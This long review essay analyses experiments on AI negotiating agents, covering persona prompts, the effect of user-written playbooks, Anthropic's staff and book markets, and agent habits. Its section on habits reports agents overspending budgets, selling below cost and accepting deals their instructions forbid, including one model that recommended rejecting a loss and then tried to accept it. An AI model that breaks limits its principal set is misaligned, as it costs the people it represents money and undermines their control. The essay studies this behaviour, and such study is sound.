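The size of the gap suggests that the goods did differ. The $26 difference is more than the average price of everything sold in the market, which would be an unusually large markup on ordinary mugs and paperbacks. Overpriced goods should also sell less often, but the aggressive sellers' items sold slightly more often, if anything. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out overpricing, and both different goods and higher markups could explain part of the gap.

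Asking prices can probably affect what a seller gets. *Searching with Non-binding Asking Prices* (Zhou, 2026) studied home sales in Toronto, where an asking price doesn't bind the seller but still affects what buyers do. Sellers there can list low to attract competition and sell quickly, or list high and wait longer. The staff market lasted a week, so an owner who listed too high had little time to wait. First offers also predicted final prices in the one-price game, where quality couldn't explain the link because the goods were identical.

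In the staff market, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. Some of Opus's advantage here probably came from its higher asking price.

The comparison between the model and the instruction is therefore uneven, because the $2.68 for an Opus seller includes anything the model gained by listing an item at a higher price, while the $0.95 for an aggressive seller excludes anything the owner gained by asking for more in the interview. The $0.95 is the relevant figure for an owner who has already set the asking price and is choosing between two sentences to put in a prompt. Neither $0.95 nor $6 shows whether being tough earns sellers more in general, because that would take a figure that includes the effect of the asking price but excludes the quality of the goods.

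The $0.95 is also uncertain because the article reports the result in dollars, while the outcome in the regression is a share of the spread. Converting that share to dollars requires multiplying it by a dollar spread, which the article's footnote doesn't give. If the spread was $10, $0.95 means that aggressive sellers captured 9.5 percentage points more of it; if it was $30, they captured about 3 points more. The dollar estimate and its interval depend on the spread chosen, but multiplying by a fixed amount wouldn't change the p-value, so the effect would remain statistically insignificant.

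### Instructions that people chose for themselves

As in the MIT competition, people chose their own instructions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected prices. Someone clearing out a cupboard may ask for a friendly agent and also accept $5 for anything in it, which would make aggressive instructions look more effective than they were. Someone who expects low offers for an unpopular item may ask for a tough agent, which would have the opposite effect. The adjustment for asking and minimum prices accounts for some of these differences, but not for how much other people wanted the goods.

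Errors in Claude's classification would usually make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the true gap. If 10% of the people in each group belonged in the other one, the measured gap would be 80% of the true gap. Some participants must have been hard to classify, such as an owner who says "don't go below $30, but be nice about it".

For people like Mark, a lower price might not have been a failure. He wanted to help colleagues take up hobbies and make things, and every deal was with someone he might see at work. An agent that gave up $3 to keep a colleague happy would have been doing what he asked.

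### Why toughness might do less in a market

In the persona game, the competitive prompt raised the seller's price by 8.42 in a bargaining zone 20 wide. No effect close to that size appeared in the staff market, though the estimates are imprecise. Several differences between the two settings could explain this, but the data don't show which mattered.

The agents in the persona game had a cost or a ceiling but no asking price, so a persona could affect the seller's opening price. In the staff market, the interview had already supplied asking prices and often the owner's minimum, which left less room for the word "aggressive" in a prompt to affect the price.

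The persona game also restricted one buyer and one seller to bargaining with each other for up to ten turns. In a market, a seller who receives a very low bid can wait for someone else, and a buyer who finds a seller stubborn can look at other listings. Bids from rival buyers raised the price of the ruby, and a buyer who held out for $40 would have lost it. This competition limits how much either side can gain by being difficult, but it wouldn't have been equally strong for every item, since a bag of 19 ping-pong balls probably had few rival bidders.

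The prompts also differed in strength, since an employee who asks for hard bargaining with colleagues may mean something milder than the "cutthroat" persona. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

### What the owners noticed

The owners mostly didn't notice which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

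People would probably find it just as hard to judge the effect of their own instructions. Each owner sees only a handful of prices for different objects, not what the agent would have got with another prompt. An owner whose tough agent sells a bike for $65 may credit the toughness, even though the same agent might have got $65 with a polite prompt.

### A second market, with books

Experimenters can remedy this by choosing the instructions themselves and running the same market many times. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment of this kind. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

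The researchers later reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in the first market, because a participant's goods and personality no longer determined which instructions the agent received.

As in the persona game, the ranking depends on which models and instructions the researchers compared. The owners also wanted a book to read, so the result may not apply to a seller who wants the highest price.

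The book market suggests that principals can also use the prompt to tell the agent about themselves. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same books based on a five-minute chat with them. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. In the first market, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A line in the prompt about what he owned would have prevented that, however aggressively the agent bargained.

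## When people write their own agents' instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell the same used car. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, yet some people's agents did consistently better than others'. Anthropic found this hard to reconcile with its own result, but people in this experiment had much more freedom over the prompt. Both results can be true, because a whole set of instructions can matter a lot even if a request to be aggressive matters little.

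### One car and 299 authors

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Without a deal, the seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. Each pair therefore had $4,000 to divide, and both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree. Every participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The researchers showed participants good and bad examples and let them run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting.

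Each participant's bonus was the average gain of their two agents, divided by 1,000. A participant whose agents split the $4,000 evenly in both roles would earn $2, and an extra $500 of average gain would add 50 cents. This gave people little reason to keep testing a prompt, so some of the differences in results may come from how much effort they chose to make.

According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people wrote playbooks, all the agents ran on the same model, and the buyers met the sellers in a round robin with up to 12 rounds per negotiation. If each person's buyer met every other person's seller, there were about 89,000 negotiations. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, so its summary is a weaker source than the researchers' own slides and abstract.

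For comparison, 304 people bargained with each other in real time over the same car, in 152 pairs. Each person took one role and had one partner.

### Separating the author from luck

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so two identical playbooks would not always get the same price. Imas and colleagues took this randomness as their null hypothesis: if agents are objective, it should explain all the variation in results. They could test this because each playbook faced many counterparts. The standard way is to split the seller's gain into parts:

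gainᵢⱼ = average + sᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is how much more seller i's playbook earns than the average across all buyers, and bⱼ is how much buyer j's playbook raises or lowers what sellers get. The rest, eᵢⱼ, is luck or something particular to that pair. Suppose the average gain is $2,000. If a seller whose playbook adds $300 meets a buyer whose playbook subtracts $400, the predicted gain is $1,900. If the seller actually gains $2,050, the remaining $150 is eᵢⱼ.

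eLLMo reports that the buyer and seller effects together accounted for about 73% of the variation. In a full round robin, pure luck would have produced a figure below 1%, so the null hypothesis fails badly.

The 73% measures differences between prompts, though it is often described as the influence of the person. Each author submitted only one playbook per role. If Ann's seller does well, she may be good at instructing agents, or she may have written one lucky sentence that she wouldn't write again. Two playbooks per author for each role would separate these explanations. Without that, 73% is an upper limit on how much lasting differences between people mattered. The figure also depends on who took part, since a few terrible playbooks would raise it.

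### Were agents more varied than people?

*Agentic Interactions* reports in its abstract that outcomes were, "if anything", more dispersed between agents than between people. eLLMo puts the difference in variance at 16.5%, so the standard deviation was about 8% larger. With only 152 human pairs, the estimate of the human variance has a standard error of roughly 11%, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison does show that giving everyone the same model and the same goal didn't make the outcomes noticeably more uniform.

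In *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview from Empiricrafting, Imas attributes the greater spread to a missing social norm. People often agree to split the difference, but the agents did so only when instructed to. A few people told their agents to finish by proposing 50/50, and the agents did. eLLMo reports that about 35% of the human deals were even splits, compared with 14% of the agents' deals.

The smaller share of deals at the midpoint could by itself explain more than the reported increase in variance. Suppose the human deals away from the midpoint had a variance of V around it. With 35% of deals exactly at the midpoint, the overall variance is 0.65V. If only 14% were at the midpoint and nothing else changed, it would be 0.86V, an increase of 32%. The reported increase is about half that, so the agents' results away from the midpoint may have varied slightly less than people's.

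### Traits the agents never saw

The researchers also measured participants' characteristics, which according to eLLMo included demographics, the Big Five traits, attitudes to risk and delay, behaviour in economic games, negotiating experience and scores on a test of reflective thinking. Together, these characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in how agents performed.

Part of that may be noise. If the figure refers to differences between authors, 20 traits unrelated to the results would still appear to explain about 7% of the differences among 299 people.

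The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, so any effect of gender or personality must have come through the instructions themselves. In Huang and Hadfi's simulations, by contrast, the researchers put the trait itself into the prompt. An agreeable person may write tough instructions because they know they give in too easily. Imas describes a separate study, still running at the time of the interview, in which people could program an agent's preferences. They mostly gave it the preferences they aspired to rather than the ones they acted on.

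That may help explain why some patterns "sometimes reversed" between the human and the agent negotiations, as the abstract puts it. In one case from eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained with people, but women's seller agents did better than men's. Perhaps a seller who finds it awkward to insist on a high price in a live conversation can write the demand down once and leave the agent to repeat it. The reversal is less certain than either gap alone, because it compares one group of people with another and combines the errors of both estimates.

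### What could carry the effect?

Imas explains the differences with an idea that Misra calls foundation priors. A conventional program told to buy a car with a budget of $10,000 would use the budget and ignore everything else in the request. On this view, a language model uses the whole text to infer what kind of writer or character it should continue as. Wording that contains no useful information about the car or the budget can therefore change how the model bargains.

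The experiment fits this idea, but it would also fit a much simpler one, which is that the strategies people wrote contain orders. Suppose a seller's agent is told to open at $22,000 and concede $200 a round, while the buyer's is told to open at $18,000 and concede $400. They meet in the seventh round at about $20,667, two-thirds of the way from the buyer's opening offer to the seller's, whatever tone either agent uses. If both concede only $150 a round, they are still $400 apart after 12 rounds and both earn nothing.

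Limits can do the same damage. If an author writes "never accept less than $20,000", the agent turns down $19,500 from a buyer who won't go higher, and the author ends up with the $18,000 trade-in. If two authors each tell their agents to insist on slightly more than half, the agents will never make a deal with each other.

Tone might still matter, for example if a friendly seller persuades a buyer's agent to concede faster than its playbook suggests. Longer playbooks might do better because they cover more situations, or just because the people who wrote them also ran more tests.

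Imas and colleagues also tried to predict results from the prompts themselves, using embeddings. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings of the prompts explained 63% of the variation in results, against 16.9% for the writers' traits. The prompts therefore seem to contain far more of the relevant information than a profile of the people who wrote them, as one would expect if the agents see only the prompts.

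An embedding often has hundreds of numbers or more, so with only 299 authors, the 63% could be partly an accidental fit unless the researchers restricted the embedding or tested it on new playbooks. The embedding also combines the opening price, the limits, the tone and the amount of detail. Finding out which of them mattered would require changing one element of a playbook and rerunning it against the same counterparts.

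### Machine fluency

Writing a good playbook takes what the researchers call machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's own objective. They could measure this skill in money because they gave everyone the same objective. If one person's agents earned less than another's against the same opponents, that person had written worse instructions for the task. In Anthropic's staff market, by contrast, a low price might have been what a generous owner wanted.

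The abstract says that a person's "individual types" predict machine fluency. eLLMo describes machine fluency as the 83% of the variation that the measured traits don't explain. The abstract's version makes more sense, since that 83% also includes lucky phrasing and the model's randomness.

Writing good instructions for a negotiating agent may be a new skill, or it may just be skill at bargaining. A good negotiator knows when to open high and how slowly to concede, and can put that in the instructions. Different people took part in the human and agent negotiations, so the researchers couldn't check whether the best negotiators also wrote the best prompts. If the gender reversal is real, it suggests that the two skills differ at least partly.

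eLLMo also says that participants instructed buyers more effectively than sellers. That conclusion doesn't follow just because buyers got the better prices. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the model may have been a stronger buyer than seller by default, as several models were in the buying and selling game.

### Specification hazard

A person can also write a sensible instruction and find that the agent pursues a different goal. Imas and colleagues call this specification hazard. Their case that it exists rests on economic theory, and they don't measure it.

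In economics, a principal who hires an agent faces moral hazard because the agent may prefer to put in less effort, and the principal can't observe how hard it works. The usual remedy is to tie pay to results. A language model doesn't work for pay, so the prompt has to serve as the whole contract. Like other contracts, it can't cover every contingency, and what the agent does in the situations it leaves out depends on objectives that nobody can inspect directly. A seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible", to use eLLMo's example, might try to avoid conflict or to finish in as few rounds as possible.

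A low payoff alone is not evidence of specification hazard. An agent that rejects $19,500 because its author wrote "never accept less than $20,000" has followed the instruction correctly, and the mistake is the author's. To measure specification hazard, researchers could pause negotiations partway, show authors the current offers and ask what they would want the agent to do. If the agent then did something different, that would reveal a gap between the instruction and its execution.

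Keeping users involved is one possible remedy, since a user who sees each proposal can correct a misreading. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested this in a three-player bargaining game with 243 people, who could use the same model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them more control, but groups gained the most on average when they had access to the delegate. People may therefore give up some gains for the chance to catch their agent's mistakes.

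### Why the staff market gave a different answer

| | *Agentic Interactions* | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| What varied between people | The whole playbook | Whether they asked for aggression, as coded by Claude |
| How the prompt came about | Participants wrote and tested it | Anthropic built it from an interview with Claude |
| Goods | One car, the same for everyone | Hundreds of different belongings |
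| People | 299 authors | 69 employees, about 28 of them "aggressive" |
| Models | The same for every agent | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Outcome | Share of $4,000, with zero for an impasse | Chance of a sale, and prices of completed deals |

The most important difference is what varied. Aggressiveness is only one of the ways playbooks can differ, along with opening price, limits, concessions, clarity and advice on when to stop. How large would the effect of aggressiveness be if it accounted for 10% of the differences between sellers' playbooks?

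Suppose the gains in the car negotiations had a standard deviation of $1,000, and buyers and sellers contributed equally to the 73%. Differences between sellers' playbooks would then produce a standard deviation of about $600 in gains. If 41% of sellers were aggressive, as in the staff market, they would earn about $390 more than the others, about a tenth of the $4,000. For someone who asks $20 for a lamp and would accept $10, a tenth of the range is $1, close to Anthropic's estimate of $0.95 for aggressive sellers. Who wrote the prompt could therefore matter as much as Imas and colleagues found, while aggressiveness had an effect too small for Anthropic to detect.

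The MIT competition provides some direct support for this. Its entrants also wrote whole prompts, and some of their agents earned far more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the prompts for warmth and dominance, but these scores explained almost none of the variation in earnings between negotiations.

Very bad playbooks may also account for much of the gap between the two studies. If 5% of the sellers' playbooks never led to a deal and the rest gained $2,000 on average, those failures would produce about 19% of the total variation, again assuming a standard deviation of $1,000. In that case, knowing who wrote the prompt would be useful mainly for avoiding the worst playbooks. Anthropic's price estimates didn't reflect such failures because they covered only completed deals.

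The interview probably made failures of this kind rarer in the staff market. Claude asked everyone about the same things, including prices, and followed up when an answer was vague. When Rowan asked for a dramatic cowboy, Claude asked how dramatic. Someone who would have written a poor playbook from scratch could still get a usable prompt, so differences in machine fluency had less chance to affect the results.

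Anthropic didn't estimate how much its participants differed overall, which would have been the closest equivalent to the 73%. Its analysis of the number of deals removed all fixed differences between people to isolate the effect of the model. Such an estimate would also have reflected what people owned, as well as what they told their agents. The car experiment avoids this problem because everyone traded the same car.

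The studies' findings on whether better models help also seem to conflict. Imas's slides report that better models made "not much of a difference", whereas Opus got better prices than Haiku in Anthropic's study. This may be because Anthropic gave some people a stronger model than their counterparts had. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 with Haiku buyers and $18.63 with Opus buyers, although the two groups of deals involved different goods. If Imas and colleagues upgraded every agent at once, the buyers' and sellers' improvements could have cancelled out, and the result would then be little guide to what one person gains from having the better model.

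These differences remove most of the conflict. Aggressiveness may still matter, because the staff market was too small to rule that out and the 73% doesn't isolate its effect. Scoring the car playbooks for aggressiveness, as Claude did with the interviews, would show how much of the 73% it accounts for.

Who writes an agent's instructions may matter less as companies build better ways to instruct agents. Andrey Fradkin, who co-hosts the podcast, suggested to Imas that people's personal agents will pass negotiations on to specialised ones, which would make a user's exact wording less important. Imas agreed, and described the study as proof that wording can matter, not as a forecast of how much results will vary in a real economy of agents.

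## Habits that remain when the prompt says otherwise

Even a clearly written prompt doesn't always control what an agent does. Some agents close deals that their instructions forbid.

A habit persists only if the agent keeps it after being told to drop it. If an agent accepts the first offer when nobody told it to wait for a second, that shows its default behavior but not whether a prompt could change it. Most of the bargaining habits researchers have found in language models are defaults of this kind. The clearest exception is spending more than a stated budget or selling below a stated cost, though some newer models almost never do this.

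### Breaking a stated limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products from a set of cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The buyer was told three times in its prompt not to exceed the budget, once "under any circumstances", and was also told to reject any offer above it. The seller was told once in its prompt not to sell below the wholesale cost.

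| Model | Buyer over budget | Seller below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Rates averaged over all talks understate how often models overspend for people with little money. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so all the overspending happened at the three lower budgets, where the average rate was about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for o3. Most sellers broke their limit more often when the buyer's budget was below cost, and Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of those talks.

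The weakest models broke their limits most often, but among the rest, stronger bargainers didn't always break them less. The strongest bargainer, o3, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between bargaining strength and an index of several kinds of error, but this covers only six of the models and could easily be due to chance.

The experiment didn't vary the wording of the ban, so it can't show whether firmer wording helps. The results give little reason to think it does, though, since seven of the nine models broke the buyer's limit, which came with three warnings, more often than the seller's, which came with one. This comparison is rough because buyers and sellers have different incentives to break their limits.

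Some of the rarer violations may be measurement errors. GPT-4o used the buyer's latest message to judge whether the buyer had accepted, but took the price from the seller's messages. A buyer who agreed to "take it for $20,000" after the seller had asked for $21,000 could therefore count as having paid $21,000.

A later experiment shows more clearly what reduces the violations. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller seven messages to divide among three buyers, all copies of the trained Qwen buyer from their other study. They told the seller never to sell at a loss and counted any offer or acceptance below cost as a violation. They tested four models with and without reasoning before each answer, then repeated the test with five buyers who could choose their own opening offers.

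| Model | Three buyers, no reasoning | Three buyers, reasoning | Five buyers, no reasoning | Five buyers, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.4% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.3% | 3.9% | 45.3% | 0.0% |

Reasoning removed nearly all the violations for Kimi and most of them for Qwen. It did little for DeepSeek, which broke its limit in only two fewer of the 256 talks with three buyers. A larger model was not always safer. Llama-3.3-70B broke its limit in 35.9% of the talks with three buyers, compared with 21.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

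Kimi-K2.6, the only reasoning model with a trillion parameters that Liu and colleagues tested, sold below cost in one negotiation with three buyers and in none with five. These results don't support their claim that even reasoning models of that size routinely sell below cost.

At least one recent model still has this habit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it had been given its own cost or value.

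### When no deal is the right answer

An agent should walk away when the bargaining zone is empty. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) tested bargaining over 930 Amazon products. The buyer's budget was 80% of the list price and the seller's cost was the lowest price on record, which left no bargaining zone in about 5% of the talks. The buyer's prompt included the instruction "You can only buy things that cost less than your budget" and directed the buyer to quit otherwise.

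In talks that should have ended without a deal, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as the seller, GPT-4 as the buyer closed a deal in 3 of 44, ChatGPT in 8 of 42 and the small model Mistral-7B in 16 of 38. GPT-4 was better at walking away, but it also profited when the weaker ChatGPT didn't. With GPT-4 as the seller and ChatGPT as the buyer, they closed a deal in 18 of 44 such talks, and GPT-4 came out ahead on those deals overall.

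Models have also sold too cheaply to people. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), participants bargained with a model over a car with a price floor of $10,000. About 10% got a lower price. One got the car for free, and another got the model to pay them to take it.

Some agents have the opposite problem and don't stop negotiating. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, weaker buyers with small budgets had instructions to reject an offer they couldn't afford. Instead, they often kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks ran out at round 30, though they didn't lose money by doing so.

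### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where assistant agents, acting for customers, place orders with agents that represent restaurants or contractors. They instructed the assistants to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 favored it least, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

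An assistant told to get the lowest price should compare several proposals, so paying before it has done so fits poorly with the goal. But the researchers never told the assistants to wait. An instruction such as "collect three proposals before you pay" might have removed much of the bias, and we can't call the habit persistent without testing one.

The same assistants handled search results better. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for the business at the top of the list. They seem to have trouble deciding when to stop looking, rather than a general preference for whatever comes first.

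Stopping early may also have done little harm in some of these tests. To test whether list position affected the assistants' choices, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses. If they also used identical businesses to test the effect of proposal order, the assistants lost nothing by taking the first proposal. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also came close to the best possible result for customers when they started with the three businesses that best matched the request.

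When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early proposals more often came from unsuitable businesses when the list was longer, but they didn't test this separately.

Looking at more offers doesn't guarantee a better choice. In the market with three buyers, GPT-5.1 with reasoning contacted an average of 2.94 of them. Yet only 38.2% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget, about what it would have achieved by picking at random. An agent could therefore follow an instruction to compare offers and still gain little.

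### Settling too soon

An agent can obey a price limit and still concede too much. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an untrained Qwen seller was selling a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. It talked to only one of the three buyers and accepted $19.00, although another buyer had a budget of $40.11. The seller obeyed the rule against selling at a loss but made a profit of only 25 cents.

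GPT-5.1 with reasoning never broke that rule, but its deals captured only 18% of the gap between cost and list price with three buyers, compared with 42% with five. How much an agent concedes therefore depends on the number of buyers as well as the model.

Models playing the buyer tend to start too high. In the Amazon test, their average opening bids were between 81% and 100% of their budgets, and GPT-4's was 90%. A graduate student who played the buyer for 20 products opened at 69% on average. The models' high bids didn't violate the rule about staying within the budget, which doesn't specify where to open.

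Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents to get the lowest possible price, but those with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. They concluded that agents with plenty of money tend to accept a price as soon as it falls within their budget.

Part of the gap is unavoidable, however. A Toyota Camry in the dataset had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. A buyer whose budget was halfway between the two needed a 10% discount to buy the car. A fairer comparison would be between buyers whose budget equalled the retail price and buyers who had 20% more, because neither group needed a discount.

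Some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the retail price. This happened with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models, but not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini. It often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. One version of the buyer's prompt in the paper includes an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but the full version in the appendix doesn't, so it's unclear whether these buyers broke a secrecy rule or never had one.

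There is good evidence that instructions can reduce this kind of over-concession. The competitive prompt did so in the persona game, and the user's advice did so in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

Cosentino and colleagues required their agents to name a trade before every offer. The agents accurately identified what the other side valued and often made concessions on those points, but they still didn't consistently ask for something they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

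Splitting the difference looks even less like a fixed habit, since according to Imas the agents in the car experiment did it only when told to. The experiment didn't test whether they would still do it if told not to.

Models can still exceed a set limit to reach a compromise. In a conversation from the Amazon test, the buyer of a memory card had a budget of $32 and opened at $30. The seller wanted $35, and the buyer suggested meeting in the middle at $32. The seller then asked for $34.50. The buyer called this a good compromise in its private reasoning and accepted, going $2.50 over its budget.

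### Letting a rule choose the price

If prompts control a model's language better than its numbers, it might help to let ordinary software choose the numbers. Xia and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called OG-Narrator. A fixed rule sets the buyer's offers, and the model only writes the messages that go with them. The offer on turn t is:

offer = (0.5 + 0.5 × t / T) × budget

Here T is the maximum number of turns, and t starts at zero. With a budget of $80 and ten turns, the buyer offers $40, $44, $48, and so on. It accepts as soon as the seller asks for no more than the buyer's next offer, so it can't exceed its budget.

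The table shows the results for seven models with ChatGPT as the seller. The deal rates cover only talks with a bargaining zone. The profits are averages over all valid talks, calculated from the published totals. A profit of 1 equals the full gap between budget and cost.

| Buyer | Deal rate, model alone | Deal rate, with the rule | Profit, model alone | Profit, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
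| Phi-2 | 14% | 88% | −0.03 | 2.27 |
| Yi-6B | 27% | 83% | −0.22 | 1.97 |
| Yi-34B | 34% | 90% | −0.17 | 1.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% | 86% | −0.55 | 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 31% | 78% | −0.42 | 1.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% | 76% | −0.13 | 1.24 |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 83% | −1.16 | 1.08 |

On average, every model lost money when it chose its own offers but made money with the rule. Deal rates also rose, even though buyers opened much lower. The rise reported in the abstract, from 26.67% to 88.88%, doesn't match any single model in the results.

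The profits are too large to be a normal result of good bargaining. An average above 1 means that the buyer gained more than the two sides had to share, so the seller must have lost money overall. The seller's cost averaged 51% of the list price, while the rule's opening offer was 40%. A competent seller would have refused an offer below its cost, but ChatGPT must often have accepted one. Measuring profit against the width of the zone also exaggerates some of these losses, because a $5 loss counts as five zones when the zone is $1 wide.

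Under this rule, the buyer's offers rise to its full budget whatever the seller does, so a better seller could take almost the entire zone of possible agreement by waiting.

The rule also fixed problems that had little to do with choosing a price. Phi-2, a small model without chat training, completed 47 negotiations in the required format without the rule and 890 with it. Qwen-7B mistakenly acted as the seller at the start of 99% of its conversations.

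Xia and colleagues changed both who chose the offers and what the offers were, so their experiment is weak evidence that prompts can't control numbers. They didn't test a buyer with a prompt such as "open at half your budget and add 5% of the budget each turn". If a model followed that prompt and did just as well, its original problem would have been a poor choice of strategy. If it drifted from the schedule, the problem would be following numerical instructions.

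GPT-5.1's results suggest that the idea is now too broad. The model almost always kept to the numbers stated in its prompt, but still chose poorly when the prompt left a number open.

### Why would an agent break its limit?

One explanation for these habits is training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* argues that models learn to be fluent and agreeable, while negotiation requires them to hold firm to numerical limits. Liu and colleagues argue that people who rate a model's answers tend to reward agreeableness, so the model learns to concede. The buyer who called an unaffordable price a good compromise fits this explanation, as do the sellers who gave in when the buyer's budget was below their cost.

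Agreeableness can't explain everything, though. The buyers who haggled until round 30 were not eager to agree. Of the Qwen3-30B versions with and without reasoning, one broke its limit about ten times as often as the other. If the two share most of their training, as their names suggest, a general tendency to please can't explain that difference.

That difference is more consistent with weak numerical reasoning. Comparing $34.50 with $32 is easy on its own, but the model has to do it while following the conversation and writing a reply. Reasoning gives it a chance to check the comparison. The high violation rates of some small models also suggest weak numerical reasoning.

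An agent can identify the right decision and still act against it. In one conversation from *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 recommended rejecting a loss-making offer in its written explanation, then tried to accept it. Poor arithmetic can't explain that mistake, though a single conversation can't show how common it is.

Liu and colleagues' training of their own seller also suggests that ability wasn't the main problem. They rewarded a Qwen model for profit and penalized it for violations. Over the first 12 of 72 training updates, sales and offers below cost fell from about 25% of talks to 0.5%. Twelve updates seem too few to teach a model to compare two prices, so it could probably do this already and needed a stronger incentive to act on it. Its profit per deal stayed low until about the 30th update and then rose steadily, which suggests that keeping to a limit and bargaining well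 are largely separate skills.

Unclear instructions are a less likely cause of the violations, because "under any circumstances" leaves little room for interpretation. But the buyer's prompt from Zhu and colleagues also includes an instruction to aim to complete the transaction, and a model might give that too much weight. Ambiguity better explains early acceptance, because the prompt doesn't specify how many offers to wait for. It can also make an agent too strict, as when Eom and Khandwekar's neutral buyers walked out because they treated a target price as a hard limit.

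Better tests could separate these causes. Researchers could remove the request to complete the transaction and see whether violations fall. They could also make the agent calculate its gain before it accepts. If it correctly calculates a loss and accepts anyway, the violation isn't due to an arithmetic error. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) separately counts deals that respect a principal's original limit but not an updated one. An agent that makes this mistake may be able to compare prices correctly but be using the old limit.

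A principal can prevent the loss without knowing its cause, because software can block any deal beyond the limit. A safeguard of this kind stopped Claude Sonnet 5's loss-making trade, but both agents then earned nothing, even though a price that would have benefited both was available.

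## Whether an assigned style lasts through a long dialogue

Software can check offers against a price limit more easily than it can check whether an agent is still as tough or as warm as its instructions ask. Vaccaro and Curhan expect AI agents to keep to an assigned style more steadily than people do. Human negotiators get tired or upset and adjust to whoever they are facing. An AI agent, they argue, doesn't have these limitations, so it can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart and dominant towards one that pleads. It also starts each negotiation with the same profile, because nothing carries over from the previous one.

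The point about carrying over holds as long as the agent has no memory of earlier negotiations, as in the one-shot games of the MIT competition. Whether an agent keeps its assigned style throughout a negotiation is an empirical question. Vaccaro and Curhan propose a method for studying such questions but don't report an experiment. They also warn that the same persona may produce different behaviour in different models, and that equal steps on a warmth scale may not produce equal changes in behaviour.

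The theory they use gives some reason to doubt that an assigned style will last. It predicts that people tend to respond to warmth with warmth and to dominance with submissiveness. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have learned these reactions too. A dominant agent could then become more submissive when it meets another dominant one.

Researchers have measured persona drift mostly in general conversation, and there is much less evidence from bargaining.

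### Asking the same question at every round

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy played a user and was told, for example, to respond with lots of joy. The other was the agent under test and had an instruction such as "Always reply in French". They talked for eight rounds, and each side sent one message per round.

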